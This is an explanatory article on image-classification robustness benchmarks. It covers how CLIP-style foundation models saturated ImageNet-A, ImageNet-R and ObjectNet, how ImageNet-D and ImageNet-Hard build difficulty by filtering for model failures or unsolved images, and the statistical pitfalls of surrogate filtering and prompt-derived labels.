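# Image benchmarks rebuilt to be hard for foundation vision models

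## Why the older hard-image tests stopped separating strong models

Image classification means choosing the right label for a picture from a fixed list. Since about 2012, the standard list has been the 1,000 classes, many of them animals and household goods, in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 more that researchers hold back for testing. A model's top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which it gives the correct class the highest score. Random guessing gets 0.1%. ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network from 2015 that researchers still use for comparison, gets about 76%.

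Most ImageNet photographs are clear close-ups of an object in its usual place. But a chair is still a chair when it lies on its side, is photographed from above, or is drawn in ink. Properties of an image that can change without changing the correct label, such as pose, viewpoint, background, texture and weather, are called nuisance factors. A network trained only on ImageNet can come to rely on them, for example by treating green pasture as evidence for a cow. Around 2019, several groups built test sets to expose this reliance, and four of those test sets became standard.

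### Four tests that defeated ImageNet classifiers

ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) downloaded pictures for 200 of the ImageNet classes from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites, ran two ResNet-50s on them, and deleted every picture that the networks classified correctly or gave more than 15% confidence in the right class. Graduate students then chose clear, single-class images from the rest by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after the deletions and 80 reached the final set. The full dataset has 7,500 images.

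ImageNet-R collects renditions of objects, such as paintings, cartoons, origami, embroidery, toys and tattoos. The original ImageNet annotators were told to accept only photographs, so for *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon". Crowd workers and then graduate students checked the results, leaving 30,000 images in 200 classes.

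For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid crowd workers to photograph objects in their own homes. They told each worker which kind of object to use and assigned a random rotation, background and camera viewpoint. The set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. An ImageNet classifier can be right only on those 113 classes.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which uses algorithms to corrupt the existing ImageNet test images. It has 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The corruptions are meant to represent damage that images ordinarily suffer, rather than worst-case distortions that an attacker computes to fool one particular network.

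Models did poorly on the new sets. ResNet-50 had an error rate of 7.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the 200 ImageNet-R classes and 63.9% on the renditions. Barbu and colleagues reported that the performance of the best networks of the day dropped by 40–45% on ObjectNet. DenseNet-121 classified about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly, even though it was not used to filter the images.

### CLIP and zero-shot classification

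The change came from a different kind of training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. During training, the model compares every image with every text in a batch of N pairs (32,768 for CLIP). Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N combinations.

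This procedure never shows the model a list of classes, yet it yields a classifier for any list. Zero-shot classification means choosing a label by comparing an image with the text of each class name, without training on those classes. For ImageNet it runs like this:

1. Put each of the 1,000 class names into a short phrase, such as "an image of a [class name]", and pass the phrases through the text encoder. The result is one vector t for each class.
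2. Pass the test image through the image encoder to get a vector v.
3. Scale all vectors to length 1 and take the dot product of v with every t.
4. Choose the class with the largest product.

Most papers also convert the products into probabilities. In the notation of *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026), slightly simplified, the probability of class y is

p(y) = exp(v · t(y) / τ) / Σ exp(v · t(j) / τ)

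where the sum runs over all classes j, and τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the probability concentrates on the best match. The conversion never changes which class wins.

Foundation vision models, such as CLIP and its successors, are image models pretrained on web-scale data and reused for many tasks. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled examples, whereas a 2017 attempt at zero-shot classification had reached 11.5%. Radford and colleagues also found that zero-shot CLIP models were much more robust than supervised ImageNet models of equal accuracy, and this robustness is why the older tests stopped separating strong models.

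### What happened to the scores

*ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) scored both kinds of model on the same sets, with one crop per image. The figures are top-1 accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.75 | 75.03 | −0.72 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.21 | 71.28 | +71.07 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.39 | 87.74 | +52.35 |
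| ObjectNet | 36.18 | 66.32 | +30.14 |

CLIP and ResNet-50 score about the same on ImageNet itself, which makes their differences in the other rows informative. The ImageNet-A row somewhat overstates CLIP's advantage, because the builders removed the images that ResNet-50 classified correctly. AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, gets 1.75% there, eight times ResNet-50's score. This bias does not affect ImageNet-R or ObjectNet, whose builders did not filter by any model's mistakes.

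CLIP still had room to improve in 2023, and its successors have since made most of the possible gains. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, trained Meta's PE-Core encoders on 5.4 billion image-text pairs and compared them with the strongest rivals, including the multilingual open-weight encoders of *SigLIP 2* (2025). Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IronViT*, retested smaller models from both families under one protocol. The table also includes DINOv3, which learns from images alone and has no text encoder of its own for zero-shot use. Its scores, from *DINOv3* (2025), come from a linear probe, a single layer trained on ImageNet labels on top of the frozen encoder, so they are not strictly comparable with the rest.

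| Encoder (year of measurement) | Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet (113 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-Core G (2025) | zero-shot | 85.4 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 88.2 |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt (2025) | zero-shot | 85.0 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 88.0 |
| PE-Core L (2026) | zero-shot | 83.56 | 90.24 | 95.31 | – |
| SigLIP 2 So400M (2026) | zero-shot | 83.81 | 85.56 | 95.78 | – |
| DINOv3 7B (2025) | linear probe | 88.4 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 79.0 |

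ImageNet-R now barely separates the top models. The difference between PE-Core G and SigLIP 2 g-opt is a tenth of a point, or about 30 images out of 30,000. Model size also makes little difference: PE-Core L, with 0.3 billion parameters in its image encoder, got 95.2% when Bolya and colleagues tested it, and the 17.5-billion-parameter EVA-CLIP got 95.7%. On the shared ObjectNet classes, which contain 18,574 images according to *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), the two leaders are fewer than 40 images apart. These tests are saturated, meaning that they no longer separate strong models because the models' scores crowd near the highest score the labels allow.

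ImageNet-A separates the models a little better. The two leaders differ by 2.1 points there, and the smallest PE-Core model, at 62.4%, is far behind both. But a difference of one or two points between strong models is hard to trust, because preprocessing details can change a score as much as a new model does. Bolya and colleagues measured PE-Core L at 89.0% on ImageNet-A, while Huang and colleagues got 90.24% with the official release of the same model.

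Two of the older sets are still useful, though ObjectNet only with a harder task. When the model must choose among all 313 ObjectNet classes instead of the 113 that ImageNet shares, PE-Core G's score falls from 88.2% to 79.0%. On ImageNet-C, the error scores of the linear probes in *DINOv3* still differ widely, at 19.6 for DINOv3, 22.7 for PE-Core and 30.0 for SigLIP 2 (lower is better).

Training data probably explains much of the rise in scores. ImageNet excluded drawings and toys, but the web is full of them, so CLIP's training data included kinds of renditions that ResNet-50's lacked. Some test images may also be in the web-scale training sets. Language supervision cannot be the whole explanation, given DINOv3's results without captions. Training technique matters too. Bolya and colleagues held their data fixed at 2.3 billion image-text pairs and changed the recipe step by step. Raising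 the image resolution in the last stage of training added 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.4 points on an average of six tests that includes ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Stronger random cropping and colour changes added 2.4 points on ObjectNet.

The developers in that experiment watched the old hard sets while they tuned the recipe, so those sets were no longer an independent check on the result. The gains on ObjectNet may well carry over to other photographs of oddly placed objects, but ObjectNet scores can't establish that. Taesiri and colleagues also note that objects in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet tend to sit near the middle of the frame, so part of any improvement may reflect better framing.

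The choice of encoder now matters more than almost anything a researcher does with it afterwards. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fits a simple classifier on a frozen PE-Core L, using 16 ImageNet images per class. The classifier averaged 82.8% on four shifted test sets, while the best reported method built on CLIP averaged 61.6%.

### Three things that people call a gap

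Papers on hard-image tests speak of a "gap" in at least three senses, and a model can show one without the others.

The simplest measure is the drop in accuracy from an ordinary test to a harder one. ResNet-50, for instance, drops 56 points, from 92.1% on the ordinary test to 36.1% on ImageNet-R. The comparison is fair only if both tests use the same classes, and in published tables they often don't. PE-Core G scores higher on ImageNet-A (92.6%) than on ImageNet (85.4%), but the classes in ImageNet-A are easier to tell apart. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including pairs as similar as the Norwich and Norfolk terriers, while ImageNet-A has 200, chosen so that confusing them would be a glaring error. Even older classifiers get 90% or more on ordinary photographs of those 200 classes.

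A shortfall against people compares the model with human observers on the same images, and it can differ a good deal from a drop. If a test contains blurred or mislabelled pictures, people and models both lose accuracy, and the model may show a large drop with no shortfall. On other tests, models lose accuracy and people don't. Models lost 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2, a second ImageNet test set that another group collected in 2019 by imitating the original procedure. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which people do about equally well on both sets, and concludes that an ideal classifier should have no substantial gap between the two. For ImageNet-A, the only human figure from its builders is an estimate of about 90% for their own graduate students. PE-Core G scores higher, but the estimate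 is rough and the students had memorised the class list, so the comparison is better evidence that the shortfall has become small than that the model has overtaken people.

The last sense is a shortfall against the accuracy that one would predict from the reference test. Taori and colleagues motivate it with two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% on the reference test and 75% on the harder one; model B scores 90% and 76%. B is better on both, yet it loses 14 points where A loses 5. To separate robustness from general ability, Taori and colleagues took 78 networks trained on ImageNet in the usual way, plotted reference accuracy against accuracy on the harder test, and fitted a straight line after stretching both axes with the logit transform, log(p / (1 − p)). The line gives a baseline β(x), the accuracy that an ordinary model with reference accuracy x gets on the harder test. The effective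 robustness of a model f is its distance from that line:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the reference test and acc₂ is accuracy on the harder one. In an invented example, the line predicts an acc₂ of 68% for a model with an acc₁ of 80%, and 80% for a model with an acc₁ of 90%. Model A has an acc₁ of 80% and an acc₂ of 75%, so its ρ is 75 − 68 = +7 points. Model B has an acc₁ of 90% and an acc₂ of 76%, so its ρ is 76 − 80 = −4 points. B is more accurate than A on both tests, but its acc₂ is below the line's prediction.

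Few models showed much effective robustness when the measure was introduced. Reference accuracy predicted ObjectNet accuracy very closely (r² = 0.95), and most of the 86 models given special robustness treatments stayed near the fitted line on the newly collected photographs. Only training on larger and more varied data regularly raised models above the line, and the best of the highly accurate ones were about one to two points above it. CLIP's margin is an order of magnitude larger. CLIP ViT-L/14 and ResNet-50 have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, so the 30-point gap between them on ObjectNet is roughly CLIP's effective robustness, if ResNet-50 represents the whole line.

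Effective robustness is a weak guide to current models because it depends on which models the baseline line was fitted to. That line describes networks trained only on ImageNet, and every strong encoder of 2026 has seen far more data, so being well above it no longer distinguishes one from another. On ImageNet-A, a single line does not even fit, because the images were filtered using ResNet-50. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance, while accuracy rises steeply among stronger models.

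Since 2022, researchers have built replacements from generated images, from images left over from earlier tests, and from photographs in which they vary one nuisance factor at a time. Do these tests reopen a gap for models trained on the web, and in which of the three senses? Any gap could come from a real weakness in recognition, but also from wrong labels, an awkward answer format or the way the images were selected. How long does the gap last? In less than six years, ImageNet-A went from a test that ResNet-50 failed almost completely to one on which the best encoders exceed 90%.

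## Difficulty made by keeping only the images that models get wrong

ImageNet-A lost most of its difficulty once models became much better than the ResNet-50 that had filtered it. The obvious next step was to filter again with stronger models, and Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, did so with CLIP. They also replaced web photographs with pictures from an image generator, which can put any object in any setting on request. (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2022) had already published an unrelated test called *ImageNet-D*, which covers paintings, sketches, clip art and other domains.)

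### From prompts to a test set

Zhang and colleagues generated the images with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture that fits a text prompt remains. They took the 113 object classes found in both ImageNet and ObjectNet and paired each with 547 backgrounds, textures and materials from Broden, a collection of pictures labeled for such properties.

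| Nuisance factor | Number of values | Prompt | Example | Images in the final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 468 | A [category] in the [background] | A backpack in the wheat field | 3,764 |
| Texture | 47 | A [texture] [category] | A knitted backpack | 498 |
| Material | 32 | A [category] made of [material] | A backpack made of leather | 573 |

That makes 61,811 pairs. The generator must have produced several images for many of them, because a later training experiment used 111,098 images that the filtering models had classified correctly. If those came from the same set of candidate images as the finished test, that set held more than 115,000 images, and the 4,835 in the test are at most about 4% of it.

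Each image takes its label from its prompt. A picture made from "A backpack in the wheat field" is labeled a backpack, and any other answer counts as wrong.

An image is a *shared failure* if several models all predict the wrong label for it. *Surrogate models* are the models whose mistakes determine which images stay in the test. They stand in for the *target models*, which are evaluated on the finished test and had no part in choosing its images. The surrogates' shared failures are *transferable* if target models also score low on them. Zhang and colleagues set no threshold for "low", so transferability is a matter of degree. It describes a set of images relative to a target model, because a single image has no accuracy.

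To see how many surrogates they needed, the builders made trial sets from the shared failures of one to eight models and ran three targets on each set. The targets were CLIP ViT-B/16 and two multimodal language models, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which accept images and answer in words. Every target's accuracy fell as the number of surrogates rose, but the fall slowed beyond four. The final four surrogates were:

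- CLIP ViT-L/14
- CLIP ViT-L/14 at a higher image resolution (336 pixels)
- CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder
- an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels

Because a generator can also draw the wrong thing, graduate students looked through the shared failures, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the labels. Each worker saw the name and definition of the intended object beside the picture and answered whether they could recognise the object in it and whether the thing pictured could be used as that object. A yes to either question was enough to accept the label. Every batch of up to 20 images included one that plainly showed the object, one that plainly did not, and two that appeared twice, and the builders discarded answers from anyone who failed these checks. The 679 workers who passed completed 1,540 batches, with an agreement of 91.09%.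 The builders collected ten answers per image, so 1,540 batches of 20 cover about 3,000 of the 4,835 images, and the agreement figure applies only to that sample.

### How ordinary classifiers and CLIP scored

Zhang and colleagues tested 25 models. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent for seven of them. The first four learned from ImageNet labels, and the CLIP models classified zero-shot.

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
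|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 56.85 | 21.85 | 7.43 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.66 | 32.34 | 12.64 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.18 | 34.41 | 14.40 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.14 | 34.79 | 12.00 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.48 | 42.89 | 21.96 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.06 | 43.67 | 21.61 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 54.87 | 21.90 |

Accuracy is 55 points lower than on ImageNet for ResNet-101 and 46 points lower for CLIP ViT-B/16. The multimodal language models scored between 50% and 73%, but they chose between only two options, so their scores are not comparable with those of the other models.

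CLIP still beats the ordinary classifiers on ImageNet-D, even though three of the four surrogate models used to filter the images were CLIP models, but the differences within the CLIP family nearly disappear. CLIP ViT-B/16 is 11 points ahead of CLIP ViT-B/32 on ObjectNet, while on ImageNet-D the two are 0.3 points apart, or about 14 images. A test that is much harder for every model can therefore be worse at distinguishing between them.

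The meaning of these percentages depends on how many classes the models chose among, which the appendix to *ImageNet-D* (2024) does not state. The images belong to 113 classes, but an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 outputs, so the scorer must decide whether to ignore the other 887. Zhang and colleagues report that ResNet-50 scores 65.82% on ordinary ImageNet, where the usual figure over all 1,000 classes is about 76%. Cutting the options to 113 would normally raise the score above 76%. Most likely, the ordinary classifiers kept all 1,000 options and were tested only on photographs from the 113 shared classes, many of which are household objects that are harder to tell apart than ImageNet's animals.

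It is less clear which list of class names CLIP chose from. One of the wrong answers that Zhang and colleagues print for CLIP is "mixing/salad bowl", ObjectNet's name for a class that ImageNet calls "mixing bowl". CLIP may therefore have chosen from a list of ObjectNet names, although the builders could also have renamed its answers afterwards. If CLIP had 113 options and the other networks had 1,000, part of CLIP's lead comes from the shorter list.

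### Attempts to raise the scores

Zhang and colleagues tried four training methods that make a ResNet-50 more resistant to the corruptions in ImageNet-C. SIN renders the training images in the style of other images, AugMix blends several distorted copies of each image, and DeepAugment passes the images through image-processing networks with deliberately altered weights. ANT trains the classifier against noise that a second network tunes to be as harmful as possible.

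| Training method | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | ImageNet-D accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.74 | 10.22 |
| SIN | 78.45 | 8.81 |
| AugMix | 74.70 | 8.75 |
| ANT | 76.74 | 10.09 |
| DeepAugment | 70.31 | 9.37 |

All four methods helped on ImageNet-C and none helped on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion from this result when they say that ImageNet-C does not capture real robustness. An ordinary ResNet-50 was one of the surrogates, so the filter had already removed every picture that this network got right, and four networks with the same architecture start at a disadvantage on the rest. The 10.22% in the top row is also odd, because the surrogate itself, scored in the same way, would get exactly 0%. Either that row shows a different ResNet-50 or the scoring rules changed between the filter and the test.

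Pretraining on ImageNet-22K, the much larger collection from which the 1,000-class set comes, raised the accuracy of a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, on all three parts of ImageNet-D, with the largest gain on backgrounds. Changing only the architecture, from a ViT to a Swin Transformer or ConvNeXt, raised accuracy on backgrounds and slightly lowered it on textures and materials.

The largest improvement came from training on generated pictures. The builders took a ResNet-18 that had finished its normal training and trained it for ten more epochs with no added images, with 111,098 extra ImageNet photographs, or with 111,098 "easy" generated pictures that the surrogates had classified correctly. The two extra sets had the same number of images in each class.

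| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68 | 21.51 | 8.60 |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78 | 24.78 | 10.40 |
| Easy generated pictures | 56.56 | 26.12 | 27.86 |

Training on the easy generated pictures more than tripled ResNet-18's score on the hard ones, whereas training on more photographs of the same classes added less than two points. So a good part of the network's low score on ImageNet-D came from never having trained on generated pictures or on such odd pairings of object and setting. Little of the gain carried over to real photographs. On ObjectNet, the network trained on generated pictures scored only 1.34 points higher than the one trained on more photographs.

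### The objection from the unfiltered pool

ImageNet-D is supposed to show that unusual backgrounds, textures and materials defeat modern models. The main objection is that the filter alone could account for the low scores. The argument runs like this:

1. A test exposes a weakness to unusual settings only if models do worse because of those settings.
2. Over the whole unfiltered pool, CLIP ViT-L/14 got 95.79% on the pictures with varied backgrounds, 94.02% on the textures and 93.75% on the materials. It got 74.64% on ImageNet and 66.91% on ObjectNet. The unusual settings were therefore easy on the whole.
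3. The filter then deleted every picture that a surrogate classified correctly. CLIP ViT-L/14 was a surrogate, so its score on what remains must be 0%, whatever the pictures show.
4. Zhang and colleagues applied the same filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the result was even harder. CLIP ViT-B/16 got 11.09% on it, against 21.9% on ImageNet-D.
5. So low scores on ImageNet-D are no evidence that unusual settings cause mistakes.

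High accuracy on the pool shows that CLIP copes with most of the unusual settings, but not that the settings have no effect, because generated pictures may be easy for a separate reason. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained ResNet-50 classifiers on the output of 13 text-to-image models. The one trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the version behind ImageNet-D, got 51.6% on fresh pictures from the same generator and 30.5% on real photographs, and the difference was larger for the other 12. The paper's explanation is that generated pictures fall into classes that are easier to separate. If a generator tends to draw typical specimens, a typical backpack in a swimming pool may be easier to recognize than a real, crumpled backpack on a bed, even if the swimming pool does some harm. Measuring that harm would require pictures of the same objects in plain settings from the same generator,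 a comparison that Zhang and colleagues do not report.

The figure for filtered ImageNet photographs is also flawed. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that around 6% of ImageNet's test photographs have wrong labels. Good models tend to "fail" on those photographs, so the filter keeps them. People had checked the images in ImageNet-D, but Zhang and colleagues describe no such check for the filtered photographs, which may be why the photographs came out harder. The objection still holds, because it requires only that the filter make ordinary photographs very hard, and it did. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 scored lower on the filtered photographs too.

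### The reply from transferable failures

A defender of ImageNet-D can accept all these numbers and still argue that different models fail on the same pictures and that the filter finds them. CLIP ViT-B/16, a target model that had no part in choosing the pictures, scored 21.9% on them. If each model's mistakes fell on random pictures, the ones that four other models got wrong would be a fair sample of the pool, and CLIP ViT-B/16 would score about as well on them as on the whole pool. Hendrycks and colleagues made the same argument for ImageNet-A. They had reason to check it, because in language tests the weaker GPT-1 did not reliably fail on the examples that BERT got wrong.

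Meding and colleagues found the same clustering in ordinary ImageNet. They trained 13 variants of ResNet-18 that differed in architecture, optimiser, random seed and other settings, with an average accuracy of 69%. If all photographs were equally hard and the networks erred independently, the chance that all 13 would fail on a given photograph would be about 1 in 4 million. But all 13 failed on 14.3% of the 50,000 photographs. In a second group of 11 very different models, including CLIP, 46.0% of the photographs were "trivial" (virtually every model was right) and 11.5% were "impossible" (virtually every model was wrong). Wrong labels explain only a small part of this. People shown one trivial and one impossible photograph side by side could tell which was which 81% of the time.

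A made-up example shows that the objection and the reply can both be true. In a pool of 100,000 images, 3% are hard and the rest are easy. Every model fails on a hard image with probability 0.8 and on an easy one with probability 0.02, and the models' failures are independent within each kind. A new model is scored on the whole pool, then on the images that one, two or four other models all got wrong.

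| Images in the test | Hard images left | Easy images left | New model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 3,000 | 97,000 | 95.7% |
| One model's failures | 2,400 | 1,940 | 54.9% |
| Two models' shared failures | 1,920 | 39 | 21.5% |
| Four models' shared failures | 1,229 | 0 | 20.0% |

In the second row, for example, the new model gets 20% of the 2,400 hard images and 98% of the 1,940 easy ones right, for a total of 2,381 out of 4,340. By the last row no easy images remain, so the score is 20%, the new model's accuracy on hard images.

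The new model errs on 4.3% of the pool in every row, and only the choice of images changes. The filter does isolate a group of hard images, as the reply claims. But those images were only 3% of the pool, so the 20% figure is almost no guide to how often a model will fail in use, as the objection claims. ImageNet-D likewise keeps a small fraction of a pool on which CLIP ViT-L/14 was right about 95% of the time.

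### Why the choice of surrogates matters

In the example, two surrogates do nearly all the work. In the real trials, the targets' accuracy kept falling up to four surrogates and then fell more slowly, so the real pool is not simply a mixture of hard and easy pictures. The general rule makes the difference clear. Let p be the probability that a model fails on a given image, and let E stand for the average over the pool. If models err independently once the image is fixed, a new model's expected accuracy on the images that k surrogates all get wrong is

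accuracy(k) = 1 − E[pᵏ⁺¹] / E[pᵏ]

The denominator is the share of the pool on which k models all fail, and the numerator is the share on which the new model fails too. If p takes only two values, as above, the curve soon flattens. If p varies smoothly from image to image, the curve keeps falling. A beta distribution (from a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) that matches the first two scores in the table, 95.7% and 54.9%, gives 38% for two surrogates, 24% for four and 14% for eight. In ordinary ImageNet, 42.5% of photographs were neither trivial nor impossible for the 11 models of Meding and colleagues. When difficulty is graded like this, the score on a filtered test depends on the number of surrogates, so the 21.9% for CLIP ViT-B/16 is partly a result of the decision to stop at four.

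The difficulty also depends on which four models filter the images. Models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes, so a second CLIP model removes fewer new images than an unrelated model would, and it puts every CLIP model tested later at a disadvantage. LLaVA, one of the supposedly unseen targets, uses a CLIP image encoder.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied these effects with language tests. Their filter repeatedly trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the examples and deletes the examples that most of the classifiers get right. They applied it to four datasets, using 18 different filtering models. Stronger filtering models produced harder tests for almost all models. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and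 none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which the human annotators had disagreed. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filtering model, and a model did especially badly if it shared its pretrained base with the filter. The near-tie among CLIP models on ImageNet-D fits this pattern, though one test with one set of surrogates is not enough to confirm it.

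Filtered benchmarks also become easier as models improve beyond those used to filter them. Taori and colleagues found that above ResNet-50's level, ImageNet-A scores rise by at least eight points for each extra point on ImageNet. In a more recent example from text, Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried to remove questions from a Ukrainian judges' exam that a model could answer from the four options alone. He deleted those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer this way. With the question hidden, Haiku then scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, scored 51.5%. The filter did remove questions that were easier for most other models too, since 11 of 12 did clearly better on the deleted questions than on the remaining ones, but it did not protect the test against a stronger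 model.

### Labels that come from a prompt

A photograph's label is wrong if it misidentifies the object that was photographed. A generated image has no such object, so its "correct label" can mean either the word in the prompt or what people see in the image, and these can differ.

Generated images fairly often don't match their labels when the prompt is just a class name. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) used ImageNet's class names as prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, ran an ImageNet classifier on 50 pictures per class, and found enough mismatches to justify new prompts for 105 of the 1,000 classes. Some names are ambiguous, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Prompts for unusual materials and textures can also cause mismatches, because a generator may change the object's shape to suit the material until it no longer looks like the object in the prompt.

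Keeping only the images that models get wrong makes such mismatches much more common. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 images in the earlier example do not show the prompted object, so a model that recognizes what they do show is always marked wrong. They are 1% of the pool and hardly affect the score there. But all of them pass the four-surrogate filter, along with 1,229 hard images, so they make up 45% of the filtered set. The new model's score on that set falls from 20% to 11% because of bad labels alone. ImageNet-D therefore relies on its human check to keep the generator's mistakes from making up much of the benchmark.

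The check was lenient. Workers saw the name of the intended object and said whether they could recognise it, which is easier than naming the object without help. They could also accept anything usable as that object, which made the check looser still, since a salad bowl can serve as a soup bowl but ImageNet has a separate class for each. Zhang and colleagues write that people can easily recognise the main object, but they did not ask people to choose from the list of classes that the models faced, so the 91.09% agreement is not a human score on the test. Models score much lower on ImageNet-D than on ImageNet, but any shortfall against people has not been measured.

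Later benchmarks check their labels in different ways. *CNS-Bench* (2025) adds snow or a cartoon style to generated pictures in gradual steps. People sorted pictures into "class", "partly class" and "not class", and the benchmark's builders used their answers to evaluate automatic filters for bad pictures. *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses models to check the labels. It alters ordinary test images step by step to fool a classifier, and keeps a change only if a majority of three strong models, one of them CLIP, still gives the original class. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.26% to 30.59%. This method keeps labels stable without any human work, but it also discards the pictures that most of the three models get wrong, so it is unlikely to find the mistakes that CLIP and similar models share.

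## Difficulty as what remains after earlier tests are solved

Strong models solve most, but not all, of the pictures in the older hard sets. Collecting the unsolved pictures is an easy way to build a new test, since nobody has to generate or photograph anything. Pictures chosen this way have *residual difficulty*, meaning only that a strong model still gets them wrong, for whatever reason. ImageNet-Hard, the main benchmark of this kind, merges the unsolved pictures from ImageNet and six later test sets. To decide what counted as solved, Taesiri and colleagues gave CLIP ViT-L/14 a total of 324 attempts at each picture, each with a different framing. The attempts come from a study of zooming that they ran first, and how meaningful the benchmark is depends on that procedure.

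### The zoom study

Ordinary preprocessing resizes a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and then keeps the central 224 × 224 square. If the object is small or near an edge, the network sees little of it. Taesiri and colleagues suspected that better classifiers owe much of their accuracy to finding the right region of a picture, rather than to describing that region better. They tested this by framing each picture in many ways:

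1. Resize the picture, keeping its proportions, so that its shorter side is S pixels.
2. Divide it into a 3 × 3 grid and mark the centre of each cell.
3. Cut a 224 × 224 square around each of the nine centres, and fill any part that falls outside the picture with black.
4. Repeat for 36 values of S between 10 and 1,024.

At S = 10 the network's input is a thumbnail in a black frame, and at S = 1,024 each crop spans less than a quarter of the picture's shorter side. The 36 sizes and nine positions give 324 crops per picture. A picture counts as solvable if the network labels at least one of its crops correctly. Taesiri and colleagues call the share of solvable pictures the upper-bound accuracy, because a network could reach it only if someone who knew the answer chose the crop. The table gives the figures in per cent.

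| | ImageNet, 1 crop | ImageNet, 324 crops | ImageNet-A, 1 crop | ImageNet-A, 36 crops | ImageNet-A, 324 crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a different class each time | 0.1 | 32.4 | 0.5 | 18.0 | 100 |
| AlexNet | 56.16 | 90.03 | 1.75 | 31.37 | 42.23 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75 | 96.78 | 0.21 | 55.68 | 66.68 |
| ViT-B/32 (trained on ImageNet) | 75.75 | 97.19 | 9.64 | 68.43 | 78.03 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03 | 96.78 | 71.28 | 97.16 | 98.45 |

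ViT-B/32 reaches 98.91% on ImageNet when the scoring also accepts labels from ReaL, a later round of human labelling that allows several classes per image. This is the highest ImageNet figure in the study.

### What 324 attempts can show

ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, so with 324 attempts per image, a guesser who named a different class each time would score 100%, and one who picked classes at random, with repeats, would score about 80%. ResNet-50 scores lower than both because neighbouring crops look alike and the network keeps giving the same few answers. The 324-crop figures for ImageNet-A therefore can't be used to separate skill from luck.

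The 36-crop figures are better evidence. With 36 crops, CLIP solves 97.16% of ImageNet-A (guessing gets 18%), 89.59% of ObjectNet (guessing gets 31.85%), and 83.77% of ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings in 1,000 classes (guessing gets 3.6%). Taesiri and colleagues used the correct labels to choose the 36 crops, separately for each network and test set, by repeatedly adding the crop that solved the most remaining pictures. But all 7,500 pictures in ImageNet-A share the same 36 crops, so a guesser given the same advantage would gain only a few points.

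AlexNet's 90% on ImageNet is harder to interpret. Taesiri and colleagues ask whether a decade of progress in classifiers came mostly from learning where to look, but their results without using labels to choose crops give that idea little support. Averaging AlexNet's predictions over many zoomed-in crops raised its accuracy from 56.16% to 56.98%, while averaging over ten ordinary crops gave 59.11%. A network that had learned to locate objects might do better than plain averaging, but most of AlexNet's 34-point gain comes from using the correct label to choose the crop.

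Some of the correct answers also come from crops in which the network can't have recognised the object. In another experiment, Taesiri and colleagues masked the main objects in ImageNet photographs, leaving only the surroundings. ViT-B/32 still gave an accepted label for 13.38% of the pictures with one crop, and for 45.23% when an accepted label on any of its useful crops counted.

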